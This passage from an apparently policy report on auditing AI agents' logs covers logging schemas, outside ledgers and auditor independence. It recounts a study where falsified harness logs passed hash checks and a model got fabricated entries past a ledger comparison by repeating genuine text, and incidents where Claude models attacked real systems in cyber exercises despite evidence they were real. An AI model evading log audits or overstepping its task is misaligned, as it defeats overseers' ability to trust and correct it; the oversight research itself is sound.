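| What the agent asked to do | Tool or resource, and the action | Type of action, tool name and a hash of the parameters |
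| Whether it had permission | Authorisation decision and any risk assessment behind it | Outcome, such as "denied", and a trust level |
| What happened next | Later withdrawals of permission, and why | Outcome, such as "success", "failure" or "timeout" |
| Recipient of an email | Not listed | Only inside the hash of the parameters |
| Protection against changes | Required, method left open | Hash chain, with optional signatures |

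The most serious omission for the law firm is the recipient. Zhao and colleagues point out that AIMS requires logging the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. OWASP, a software security organisation, does ask operators to log those arguments.

The hash in Agent Audit Trail helps only if an auditor already knows what to look for. An auditor with the exact parameters of an email could compute their hash and match it to the log to confirm that the agent sent the email, but the log alone wouldn't be enough to work out whom the agent had written to.

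Neither draft creates a legal duty. Zhao and colleagues explain that "MUST" in an IETF draft refers only to what software has to do to conform to that draft. A customer could make either format binding by contract. But both drafts may change, and the current version of Agent Audit Trail expires on 19 February 2027.

Agent Audit Trail is also an unreliable guide to EU law. It gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties, although the EU had postponed them the month before. It places the six-month retention period in Article 12 instead of Articles 19 and 26. It also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life-cycle processes.

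### Binding rules elsewhere

No US federal law appears to list the fields that AI agents in general must log. Some older rules cover an activity regardless of who or what carries it out, so they also apply to agents. SEC Rule 613, for example, lists the details that US brokers must report when they originate, route, change, cancel or execute an order. If a broker's agent drafts three orders and places one, the rule covers the placed order but not the two discarded drafts.

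The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, also prescribes log fields, and Sharif maps an agent's identity, action, time and outcome onto them. Card companies enforce the standard through contracts rather than law. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but it doesn't list what an agent's log must contain.

Incident-reporting laws cover what a company must tell the authorities after something goes wrong, not what its logs must already contain. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

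### Four fields for one email

The law firm's email can show what a minimum schema would add. Suppose the firm's log currently records only the time, the agent and the tool. An investigator could tell that the agent had used the email tool, and when, but little else. Four more fields would make these questions answerable:

| Question | Fields needed |
|---|---|
| Did the agent address an email to someone outside the firm? | Recipient |
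| Did it address the same file to anyone else? | Recipient, attachment hash |
| Did someone approve this file for this recipient? | Recipient, attachment hash, approval reference |
| Did the email go out, or did something stop it? | Outcome |
| Did a file leave the firm without approval? | All four |

An investigator needs all four fields to answer the last question, the one a regulator is most likely to ask. Without the hash, for instance, the investigator might find an approval for the right recipient but couldn't tell whether it was for this file.

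With all four fields, the two attempts might look like this:

```
10:02:09  send_email  to=counsel@example.org  file=a61f
          approval=none   outcome=blocked
10:06:32  send_email  to=counsel@example.org  file=d407
          approval=g-118  outcome=delivered
```

The investigator can see that the attachment changed after the block and that the second attempt refers to approval g-118. They can then look up g-118 on the authorisation server and check that it names the same recipient and file. The outside lawyer's copy should also have the hash d407. But the hashes don't show whether the edit removed the client's bank details, so the investigator still needs the file itself.

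The first entry has an explicit "none" in its approval field because a missing value could mean either that nobody had approved the email or that the harness hadn't recorded the approval. If the schema always requires a value, a reviewer can recognise a blank as a recording fault.

### When the log needs an entry

The schema must define when the harness has to write an entry as well as which fields the entry contains, because required fields don't help if an event is never logged. Small differences in when an entry is required matter a lot. In the table below, the rejected request is one that the harness turns down before any policy check, as SWE-agent did when a model sent several tool calls at once.

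| The log needs an entry when | Blocked email | Rejected request to send an email | File pasted into an outside web form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail system accepts an email | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| The harness submits an email to the policy check | Entry | No entry | No entry |
| The model requests any action that would send data outside the firm | Entry | Entry | Entry |

The last definition works best because it covers attempts and doesn't depend on which tool the agent uses. It is also harder to implement, because the harness has to recognise that a web form or terminal command would send data out.

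The two IETF drafts require different events to be logged. One requires audit logs for decisions about permission and for later steps such as withdrawing it. The policy check's refusal would probably count, but the delivery of the email would not. The other, Sharif's, requires an entry when an agent calls an outside tool or "makes an autonomous decision", which could describe almost anything a model does.

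The labels in Agent Audit Trail also affect when the harness must write an entry. If it labels the blocked email a denied decision, it must write the entry before the action would have run. If it labels the same event a denied tool call, the general rules allow it to write the entry afterwards. For high-risk systems, the draft adds a better rule that requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message. This would cover emails and web forms, but not an agent that opened the wrong client's file.

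A schema must also define what counts as one event. If an agent sends one email to three people, one harness might log one event and another might log three. An auditor who compared either log with a mail provider's count could find a discrepancy even when no records are missing. Flight recorders largely avoid these problems because they take measurements at fixed intervals, whatever the aircraft is doing.

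Logs should also record changes to the logging itself. Sharif recommends that each session start with an entry containing a hash of the agent's configuration, the tools it can use, and whether the agent or another component is writing the log. If someone changed the configuration the week before an audit, the hash would change.

### Keeping the list current

One objection to a fixed list is that agents change faster than laws do. Rules can be slow to update. In aviation, for example, the rule on 25-hour voice recorders came eight years after investigators recommended it. The introduction to ISO/IEC's draft similarly states that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

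This is a good reason to keep technical details out of legislation. It is a weaker reason to leave out the fields in the email example, because an email's recipient, content, approver and result will matter whichever model sends it. Legislators could require those basic fields by law and leave the rest to a standard that experts revise more often. The European draft already has a section on continually reassessing which events to log.

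A NIST draft on AI documentation works in a similar way. According to Zhao and colleagues, it lets particular industries add fields to its basic templates but not change the templates themselves. The basic templates therefore still have to be right. The draft covers only models and datasets, so it has no defined field for an approval step.

Letting companies choose which events to log based on risk avoids outdated lists, but it leaves the choice to the party under oversight. The international draft requires companies to justify their choice in writing, which helps because a reviewer can challenge a weak justification before an incident.

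### Recording only what the list requires

Operators may also record only the required minimum, as the US mattress rules allow. A firm could log the four email fields and leave out any other information that might embarrass it.

The first version of Agent Audit Trail didn't specify when the harness had to write an entry. Sharif acknowledges that a log could conform to that version without showing that a policy check had stopped anything. The August 2026 revision added a mandatory field recording whether the harness wrote each entry before, during or after the action. But the harness fills in this field, so a false value could still pass a format check.

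One sensible way to limit bare compliance is to combine a list of required fields with a statement of purpose, as the EU AI Act does. Makers of biometric systems must record the listed fields "at a minimum", and their logs must also serve the general purposes in Article 12(2). A company that recorded every listed field but still couldn't monitor its system would therefore fall short of the Act's requirements.

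An overseer can also test whether a log is useful instead of only checking its fields. The auditor could give the law firm's agent trial emails that include known violations, then ask a colleague to find the violations using only the log. Zhao and colleagues suggest a related test of their own auditing method, though they haven't run it. They would start with complete records of known violations, delete some of the records or fields, and score the method's verdicts. If the firm knows about a trial in advance, it could log the trial emails more carefully than real ones.

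### Privacy

Privacy is the most serious of these objections. A log with recipients and attachments reveals who the law firm's clients are dealing with, and a log with full content also reveals what they said. EU data protection law requires data minimisation, which means collecting only the personal data needed for a given purpose.

A minimum schema can support data minimisation because it requires operators and regulators to agree on what they need. To check compliance with the approval rule, an auditor needs the recipient, attachment hash, approval reference and outcome, but not the text of the email. A firm without a schema might record everything in case it became useful, or nothing for fear of a leak.

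The firm could then store metadata and content under different rules. The periods in this table are only examples.

| | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| What it includes | Time, recipient, attachment hash, approval reference, outcome | Text of the email, attachment, prompts and the model's replies |
| Who can read it | Auditors, as part of their normal work | Named people, after a complaint or legal order |
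| How the firm protects it | Access controls | Encryption, and a record of every time someone opens it |
| How long the firm keeps it | Two years | Six months |

If people may open content only for a specific cause, the metadata has to be detailed enough to reveal that cause. An auditor who saw an unfamiliar recipient and no approval would have a reason to ask for the email. If the metadata showed only that an email had gone out, the content would stay locked until someone complained.

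Sharif is stricter and bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit log. The log stores hashes instead, and a company that needs the originals must keep them in a separate system. Hashing protects long documents well but email addresses poorly, because anyone with a list of 50,000 likely addresses could hash them all in under a second and look for a match. A keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, would prevent this, but someone would have to hold the key.

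Agent Audit Trail also lets operators delete personal data without hiding the deletion. The operator replaces the entry with a marker that keeps the entry's identifier, time and place in the chain, and adds the date of the deletion and a reason. An auditor can see that an entry was deleted and when. But the operator writes the reason, so auditors may need to check a claim such as "a client asked us to delete this".

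A dispute over ChatGPT's logs in 2025 shows why access rules may not reassure users. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT produced. In May, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted. OpenAI normally erased such chats within 30 days and objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments.

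The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from keeping their data. OpenAI said it stored the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

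Courts can therefore override an operator's deletion schedule, and encryption won't protect content that a court orders the operator to hand over. The surest protection is not to store the content. But metadata couldn't have shown whether ChatGPT had reproduced an article, just as it can't show whether the law firm's attachment contained bank details. A reasonable compromise would be to keep content only for actions that could seriously harm someone, such as sending a client's file outside the firm, and only metadata for routine work.

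### What a schema can and cannot enforce

The three law firms' logs lacked the blocked email for different reasons, but at present each firm could say that nobody had told it to record blocked attempts. If a binding schema required an entry for every attempt, all three would be in breach, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the manager at the third firm meant to hide anything.

Missing fields would also become easy to find. Using only the log, a simple program could flag every entry that lacks a recipient or an approval reference. But as Zhao and colleagues write, "No field reveals an event that was never written", so the program couldn't flag an email that the harness hadn't logged.

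Agent Audit Trail recommends that the last entry of a session state how many entries the session contains. Like the sequence numbers discussed earlier, this count would leave out a blocked attempt that the harness never recorded. An auditor could discover such an attempt only from a record that the harness didn't write.

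## Records made outside the operator's control

The harness is only one of several systems that handle an agent's actions. Messages to the model reach the provider's servers, emails pass through a mail system, and commands run on an operating system. Each can produce a record that the harness doesn't write. Chan and colleagues made an early case for such records in 2024, proposing that both operators and the owners of tools and services keep activity logs.

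### Five places to record an agent's actions

| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's interface | Requests to the model and its replies, including tool results that the harness passes back | What the tools really did, and calls to other providers' models | The provider |
| Network gateway | Traffic that passes through it, such as outgoing emails | Actions inside the firm's machines, and traffic that takes another route | The operator, or an outside service it uses |
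| Tool or website | Requests it receives and its responses | The rest of the run, and often whether a person or an agent made the request | The tool's owner |
| Payment or identity service | Payments, or approvals and permissions | Actions that need neither a payment nor a permission | A bank or payment company; the operator often runs its own identity service |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, and whether each program reported success | What happens on other companies' servers | Whoever administers the machine, usually the operator |

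An outside mail service would have no record of the law firm's blocked email, because the email never reached it. The provider's interface could capture both the attempt and the block, because the model wrote the draft on the provider's servers and the harness would normally send the refusal back so that the model could try again.

A gateway that checks tool calls before they run could also record them. Nian and colleagues describe one called Aegis, which allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the call's arguments, the decision, the result and which agent made the call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. An operator would normally run such a gateway itself, so the records, though separate, would not be independent of the operator.

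Tool owners have their own reasons to keep logs, such as preventing abuse, but their logs may not distinguish an agent from an employee who uses the same account. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an identifier to an agent's requests. The identifier could also specify who is responsible for the agent. A bank could then record that an agent had made a payment, and refuse agents without an identifier from an operator it trusted.

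An identity service can record the approval itself, as the authorisation server does in Zhao and colleagues' March emails case. But the firm's own identity team exports that server's log, so a regulator who doubts the whole firm would want an outside company to run the server.

### Reading a log with nothing to compare it with

Outside records would matter less if a careful reader could spot a false log from the log alone. Dai and colleagues used a benchmark called Hearsay to test whether readers can do this. They ran five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen software faults. Eight of the faults recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from a standard test set. Each harness attempted each fault twice, with a seven-minute limit, which gave 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers did another 140 runs with DeepSeek V4,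 and 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

They first tested whether a seal would expose a harness that wrote false records from the start. They gave aider a hash chain over its own log. In 14 runs they made it leave out a reply from the model, and in 14 others they made it add a sentence the model had not written, claiming that the agent had rerun all the tests and that all had passed. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

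The researchers then gave three AI models logs and two items that the harness hadn't written: the failing test's output from before the run and the final changes to the code. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 identified the software fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

Detecting a false log was much harder. Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. They refined the changes until a model that saw both versions side by side could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers then saw one version at a time. Twenty volunteers also read the logs, and three of them judged each log by majority vote.

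| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Share of flags that would be right if one log in ten were altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 49% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 18% |
| Human majority | 37% | 10% | 30% |

The last column is calculated from the study's figures. Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged so many unaltered logs that more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, and professional investigators might do better.

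Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude directly whether each of aider's logs was faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both caught the invented sentence more often, Claude in all 14 logs and DeepSeek in 11. That sentence mentioned a test run whose output was not in the log, whereas a missing reply left no such contradiction.

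Readers also need a reason to be suspicious. When the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in those 14 runs, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

The models also overestimated the strength of their evidence. Each had to quote passages to support its answers and label the kind of support each passage gave. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as resting on more than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check found that 69% did. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. An auditor who used a model to review logs would therefore get confident answers that often rested on the agent's own account.

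### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, recorded every request to the model and every reply. Other software recorded the programs the agent started and the files it changed. Another program copied the harness's log as the harness wrote it, which exposed later edits.

Software compared the ledger with the log by splitting both into items, such as one message from the model, one tool call or one tool result. It classified items found only in the ledger as omissions and items found only in the log as fabrications or rewrites. A short list of exemptions covered text that a harness legitimately writes itself. These two checks resemble a financial auditor's tests for completeness and occurrence.

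For the law firm, the comparison might look like this:

| Ledger | Log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to send attachment a61f | No entry | Omission |
| Harness tells the model that a policy check blocked the email | No entry | Omission |
| Model asks to send attachment d407 | The same request | Match |
| No entry | Model notes that the client agreed to the disclosure | Fabrication or rewrite |

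The researchers tested the method on several sets of logs:

| Logs tested | False or altered logs reported | Honest logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, falsified while running | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured, because the software could see the originals |
| DeepSeek runs, held out while developing the rules | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
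| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 64 of 66 is the most convincing result, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the logs existed. In the DeepSeek test, they added some exemptions after reading the logs, so the single false alarm makes the method look more accurate than it is. Most of the 37 false alarms had a harmless cause. The harness had recorded a final tool result but never sent it back to the model. An operator applying the method to a new log format could expect similar false alarms until someone adjusted the exemptions.

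The search for fabrications and rewrites raised no false alarms in the GPT-5.5 runs. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. The sample is fairly small. If the true false-alarm rate were 2%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing none in the 140 logs from all five harnesses. But the software flagged all 199 unaltered logs that the researchers compared with ledgers from different runs, so the rules weren't simply too lenient.

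### What the comparison missed

One of the two alterations missed in the 66 changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a run's last tool result. The harness never sent that result to the model, so the proxy had no copy to compare. The ledger recorded the program's exit code, a number that shows whether it finished successfully, but not the text it produced.

The comparison also doesn't cover the user's instructions, because nothing outside the harness records them. A fabricated prompt was one of the alterations missed in the DeepSeek test. This would be a serious weakness in a dispute over responsibility, since a law firm could add to the log an instruction its employee never gave.

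Dai and colleagues then gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to get fabrications past the method. Over two rounds, it tried to insert one into each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 repeated something genuine from the same log, and all of them passed under the original rules. At the law firm, this could mean placing a copy of a real approval message next to an email that nobody had approved.

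A stricter rule allows each ledger item to count as evidence for only one log entry. After a one-line fix, this rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round. But it also flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from cline, while the original rules flagged none of them.

The proxy would also fail to detect false tool results that the harness sent to the model. In 14 further runs, the researchers made a harness replace failing test results with passing ones before showing them to the model. Eleven of the runs had a failing result to replace, and the proxy recorded the false results because the harness had sent them. The operating system's exit codes revealed the substitution in all 11 and produced no false positives in 14 honest runs. An outside record of the model's conversation is therefore poor evidence of what the agent's tools did.

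### Which records the operator could change

These detection rates come from a ledger that sat outside the harness but was run by the operator, so it was not an independent record. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the harness no permission to write to the observer's part of the ledger and let it reach the network only through the proxy. These restrictions protect the ledger from the harness, but not from the person who administers the database.

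The ledger's hash chain and public timestamps would help expose later changes, but like any seal, they would not reveal that the operator had rigged the recorder from the start.

The provider's own copies were the only records the operator could not change. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the comparison produced the same findings from either source. An auditor who distrusted the operator could have used the provider's copies instead, except to detect the false test results, which only the operator's record of exit codes exposed.

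The provider's copies were also less complete in the later runs. It returned copies of 192 of cline's 268 calls (72%) and 234 of opencode's 316 (74%). All of these copies matched the ledger, but the remaining calls had no outside record to check against.

An operator that can't edit the provider's copy of a model call may still be able to prevent one from being available to an auditor. OpenAI's *List Chat Completions*, the documentation for one way of retrieving past model calls, states that this method returns only calls stored with a particular setting switched on. The software that makes the call controls that setting.

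### Three kinds of operator

The records available to a sceptical auditor depend on who runs the model. This table assumes that the agent runs on the operator's machines.

| Evidence | Firm using a hosted model | Firm running an open-weight model on its own machines | Developer using its own model internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to and from the model | Provider's copy, if it kept one | Operator's records only | Developer's records only |
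| Emails, payments and other outside actions | Records of outside services | Records of outside services | Records of outside services |
| Files read and programs run | Operator's records only | Operator's records only | Operator's records only |

#### A firm using a hosted model

If the law firm uses a hosted model, the provider may have the best independent record of the blocked email, but the firm's contract determines how long the provider keeps it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a default of 30 days for inputs and outputs sent through its API, with exceptions for legal requirements, usage policy enforcement and other agreements. That would leave time to secure the copy if someone complained the next day, but not after a delay like the one in the Philadelphia case.

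For customers with a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic stores no inputs or outputs except where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still keeps the results of automatic safety checks. Those might show that a check flagged a request, but an auditor couldn't reconstruct an ordinary email from them.

The company that made the model may not be the right one to ask for records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the cloud company is the data processor when customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service. Anthropic also offers Managed Agents, whose session transcripts it stores without automatic deletion. Customers can delete these transcripts, however, so the records are only partly independent of the operator, even on Anthropic's servers.

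Retention terms can also change quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its Fable and Mythos models, including for customers that had zero-retention agreements or used Claude through a cloud company. By September it was backing away from the requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, says this was because businesses found the models difficult to use with sensitive information. Anthropic said a new safeguards system would eventually give these customers the privacy protections of zero retention.

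An auditor who wants to rely on a provider's copies should arrange access before anything goes wrong. The firm could agree to a retention period longer than complaints usually take, or let the auditor collect copies every few weeks. The copies should come directly from the provider, as confirmations come directly from the bank in a financial audit.

#### A firm running an open-weight model

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If the law firm runs one on its own machines, no provider sees the conversation. The firm should still keep a ledger like the one in the study, because it would reveal faults in the harness. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that unless someone other than the operator holds a copy, the ledger is only a consistency check under the operator's control.

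If an operator rents machines from a cloud company, that company could be another source of evidence, though a weak one. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could identify very large deployments and ask those customers to prove that they have measures such as logging in place. This would help with an operator running thousands of agents, but it would miss a small firm's single email agent and any firm that uses its own hardware.

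The firm could hire an outside company to run the proxy and keep an independent record of the traffic through it. But the firm would still own the model and could run a second copy that wasn't connected to the proxy. Secure hardware that proves which software is running might make this harder.

For now, the best independent evidence about such a firm comes from the services its agent contacts.

#### A developer using its own model

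When an AI developer uses its own model internally, it is both provider and operator, so the operator also controls the provider's copy of the records. Comparing the records of two internal teams could expose a faulty harness or a dishonest employee. But, as with the law firm's own mail gateway, this gives little assurance to a regulator who doubts the whole company.

The false homicide tip reached the police, but many internal tasks leave even less outside evidence. An agent that changes code or deletes a file on the developer's own servers may never contact another organisation.

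A developer's agents may also work on the systems that store its logs. The isolation used in the study would be especially valuable there because it would stop an agent from changing the ledger, but it wouldn't restrict the developer. Restricting the developer would require an outside party to receive the records as the agent worked, through a feed the developer couldn't switch off unnoticed.

Chan and colleagues count internal use as deployment. They suggest that visibility may be particularly important when organisations with crucial functions, such as banks and cloud companies, build and run their own agents. These organisations also have the most control over their own records.

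### Delay, storage and upkeep

Outside recording adds too little delay for speed to be a strong objection. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call across 1,000 tool calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A run with 40 tool calls would take about a third of a second longer, while a single reply from a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. The proxy in the Hearsay study, which only recorded traffic, added about 1.2 milliseconds per call.

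Blocking legitimate work could be a bigger problem. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared test, but it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would trigger about 12 mistaken interventions. An operator that wanted only a record could avoid this by letting every call through.

The storage a ledger needs depends on its design. In the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, the information the ledger needed took up 1.08 times as much space as the logs, in addition to the logs themselves. The ledger used 2.78 times as much because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the recorder kept each version. Storing only the changes between versions would remove much of the excess.

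Upkeep is harder to estimate. The code for recording and searching is small, at about 230 lines plus 15 to 26 for each log format, but someone would have to revise the format rules when a harness changed and investigate each alarm.

### Secrets in other people's hands

A complete outside record of the law firm's model traffic would include the case files the agent read. A similar record for an AI developer might include unreleased research. Companies have good reason to resist handing over this material, and the retreat from Anthropic's 30-day requirement suggests that customers can resist successfully.

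An auditor may not need the full content of an outside record, as with the operator's own log. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an outside recorder keep only the fields needed to decide the claim in question, with limits on access and retention. For the approval rule, the mail service could keep the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash.

Model providers could do something similar by keeping a hash and timestamp for every call. The operator would store the content and produce it during an audit, and the auditor would check it against the hashes. This should work because the copies in the study matched exactly. If a hash had no matching content, the auditor could tell that the operator had withheld a call, but not what the call contained.

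Even limited records can become dangerous when a few companies hold them for everyone. Chan and colleagues warn that because a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Governments could misuse the data, and attackers could steal it. If important services accepted only agents from approved operators, users might also have to accept whatever logging those operators imposed.

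Chan and colleagues suggest limiting such requirements to high-risk tools and larger businesses. They also propose different levels of access. A regulator might routinely see totals, while an investigator would need a compelling reason, and perhaps approval from a third party, to see records that identify someone.

It makes sense to start with records that outside services already keep. The law firm's mail service has to handle its emails anyway, so an auditor who checks the delivery log doesn't create another copy of the clients' files. A new archive of every model call would be much harder to justify.

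### Actions that bypass every recorder

An outside record covers only actions that reach the recorder, so a mail service's log would miss a file sent through a web form. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that even good records cannot prove that every action went through at least one recorded path.

A log can also record an agent's actions without showing that an agent took them. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent could avoid the interfaces built for software and operate a website as a person would. The website might then log the visit under an employee's name. Tests that distinguish people from software may help, but they have to keep up with more capable agents. Requiring proof of identity for risky actions is another option, although agents might steal or forge the documents.

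The Hearsay study closed off other routes by giving the harness only one connection to the outside. This was practical because its coding tasks worked without internet access, but a law firm's agent needs email, client databases and probably the web. Each additional connection needs its own recorder, and the firm has to prevent the agent from using any connection that isn't recorded.

Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second record-keeper for each kind of consequential action and routinely comparing the records. For the law firm, this could be its mail service for emails and its bank for payments. Reading a client's file leaves no outside trace if the file is on the firm's own server. If the firm stored its case files with an outside document service instead, that service's access log would provide an independent record of which files the agent had opened.

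## Whether outside recorders and auditors stay independent

The law firm chose and pays its mail service, and it would probably choose and pay an auditor of its agent too. An outsider the firm chooses and pays has a reason to keep it happy. Two studies of pollution monitoring measured how much such ties can distort the evidence.

### Auditors that factories chose and paid

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

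Plants could take their business to more lenient audit firms despite strict formal safeguards. An audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

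Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
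3. Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These colleges never audited plants of this kind, so they had no business to win from them.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

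The colleges also visited some plants under the old rules, where auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked odd. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the improvement held within individual firms, so it can't be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme.

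About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their pollution most. More honest auditing raises reported pollution while cleaner plants lower it, so a regulator who compared only the audit reports could have missed both effects.

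Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the rules depend on each other. Without re-measurement, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee by paying the auditor on the side. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with re-measurement. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the work.

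Under the new rules, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could make sure its pollution controls were running when they came.

### Monitors that sold to the cities they monitored

Local officials in China kept manipulating air-quality readings after monitoring stations were automated. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, the central government therefore transferred nearly 1,500 stations from city governments to six private firms.

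The government chose the firms by tender and paid all their operating costs. It also assigned each firm cities in several provinces, to make close ties with local officials less likely. But a city could still buy other goods and services from the firm that ran its stations.

Fisman and colleagues found that after the transfer, the probability that a city had awarded its assigned firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. A harmless explanation is that the firm was now working in the city and was convenient to buy from. Three further results are hard to square with convenience alone:

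- The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion, which depends partly on air quality. Where the leader was 58 or older, and so too close to retirement, purchases from the assigned firm didn't rise.
- After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, while satellite readings didn't change.
- Authorities took fewer air-pollution actions against companies within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with companies 30 to 45 kilometres away. Enforcement against noise and water pollution showed no such change.

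Fisman and colleagues infer an unspoken exchange of contracts for lenient monitoring, but nobody observed one. Satellite readings are also much less precise than ground readings, and the timing of contracts wasn't random because cities chose when to sign them. The researchers argue that this timing probably makes their estimate too low, because a firm might lower its readings in advance to win a contract. By their rough calculation, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed contracts.

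The central government could have banned these purchases, but Fisman and colleagues speculate that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding for the monitoring work.

### Logs that nobody had searched

No comparable experiment exists for AI yet, but a series of incidents at Anthropic shows how the prospect of outside scrutiny can affect what an operator finds. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. An outside company, which SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* identifies as Irregular, had built the exercises.

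Anthropic found the three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of the models' runs. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These runs included a fourth incident, from January.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

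The January incident was in the logs for about seven months before anyone found it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and that third-party evaluations were its main blind spot. Anthropic began the July search only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. A minimum schema wouldn't have helped, because the logs already contained the evidence.

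Anthropic found the fourth incident itself and might eventually have done so without METR. But preparing records for an outsider made the company work out which records it had, and that exposed a mistake in its own search. This benefit depends on the outsider asking for a whole class of records. If METR had asked only for transcripts of the three known incidents, Anthropic would have had no reason to look through the rest.

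The wider search is reassuring, though less so than its size suggests. It found all four known incidents, but a method that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also knew about those four when it ran the search. An outside investigator could test the method better by hiding a larger number of invented incidents among the transcripts.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of why the models attacked real targets. In July, it said they appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that this was too strong, since the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. The company had relied too much on the models' written reasoning, which it attributed to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

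### What METR could see that the public could not

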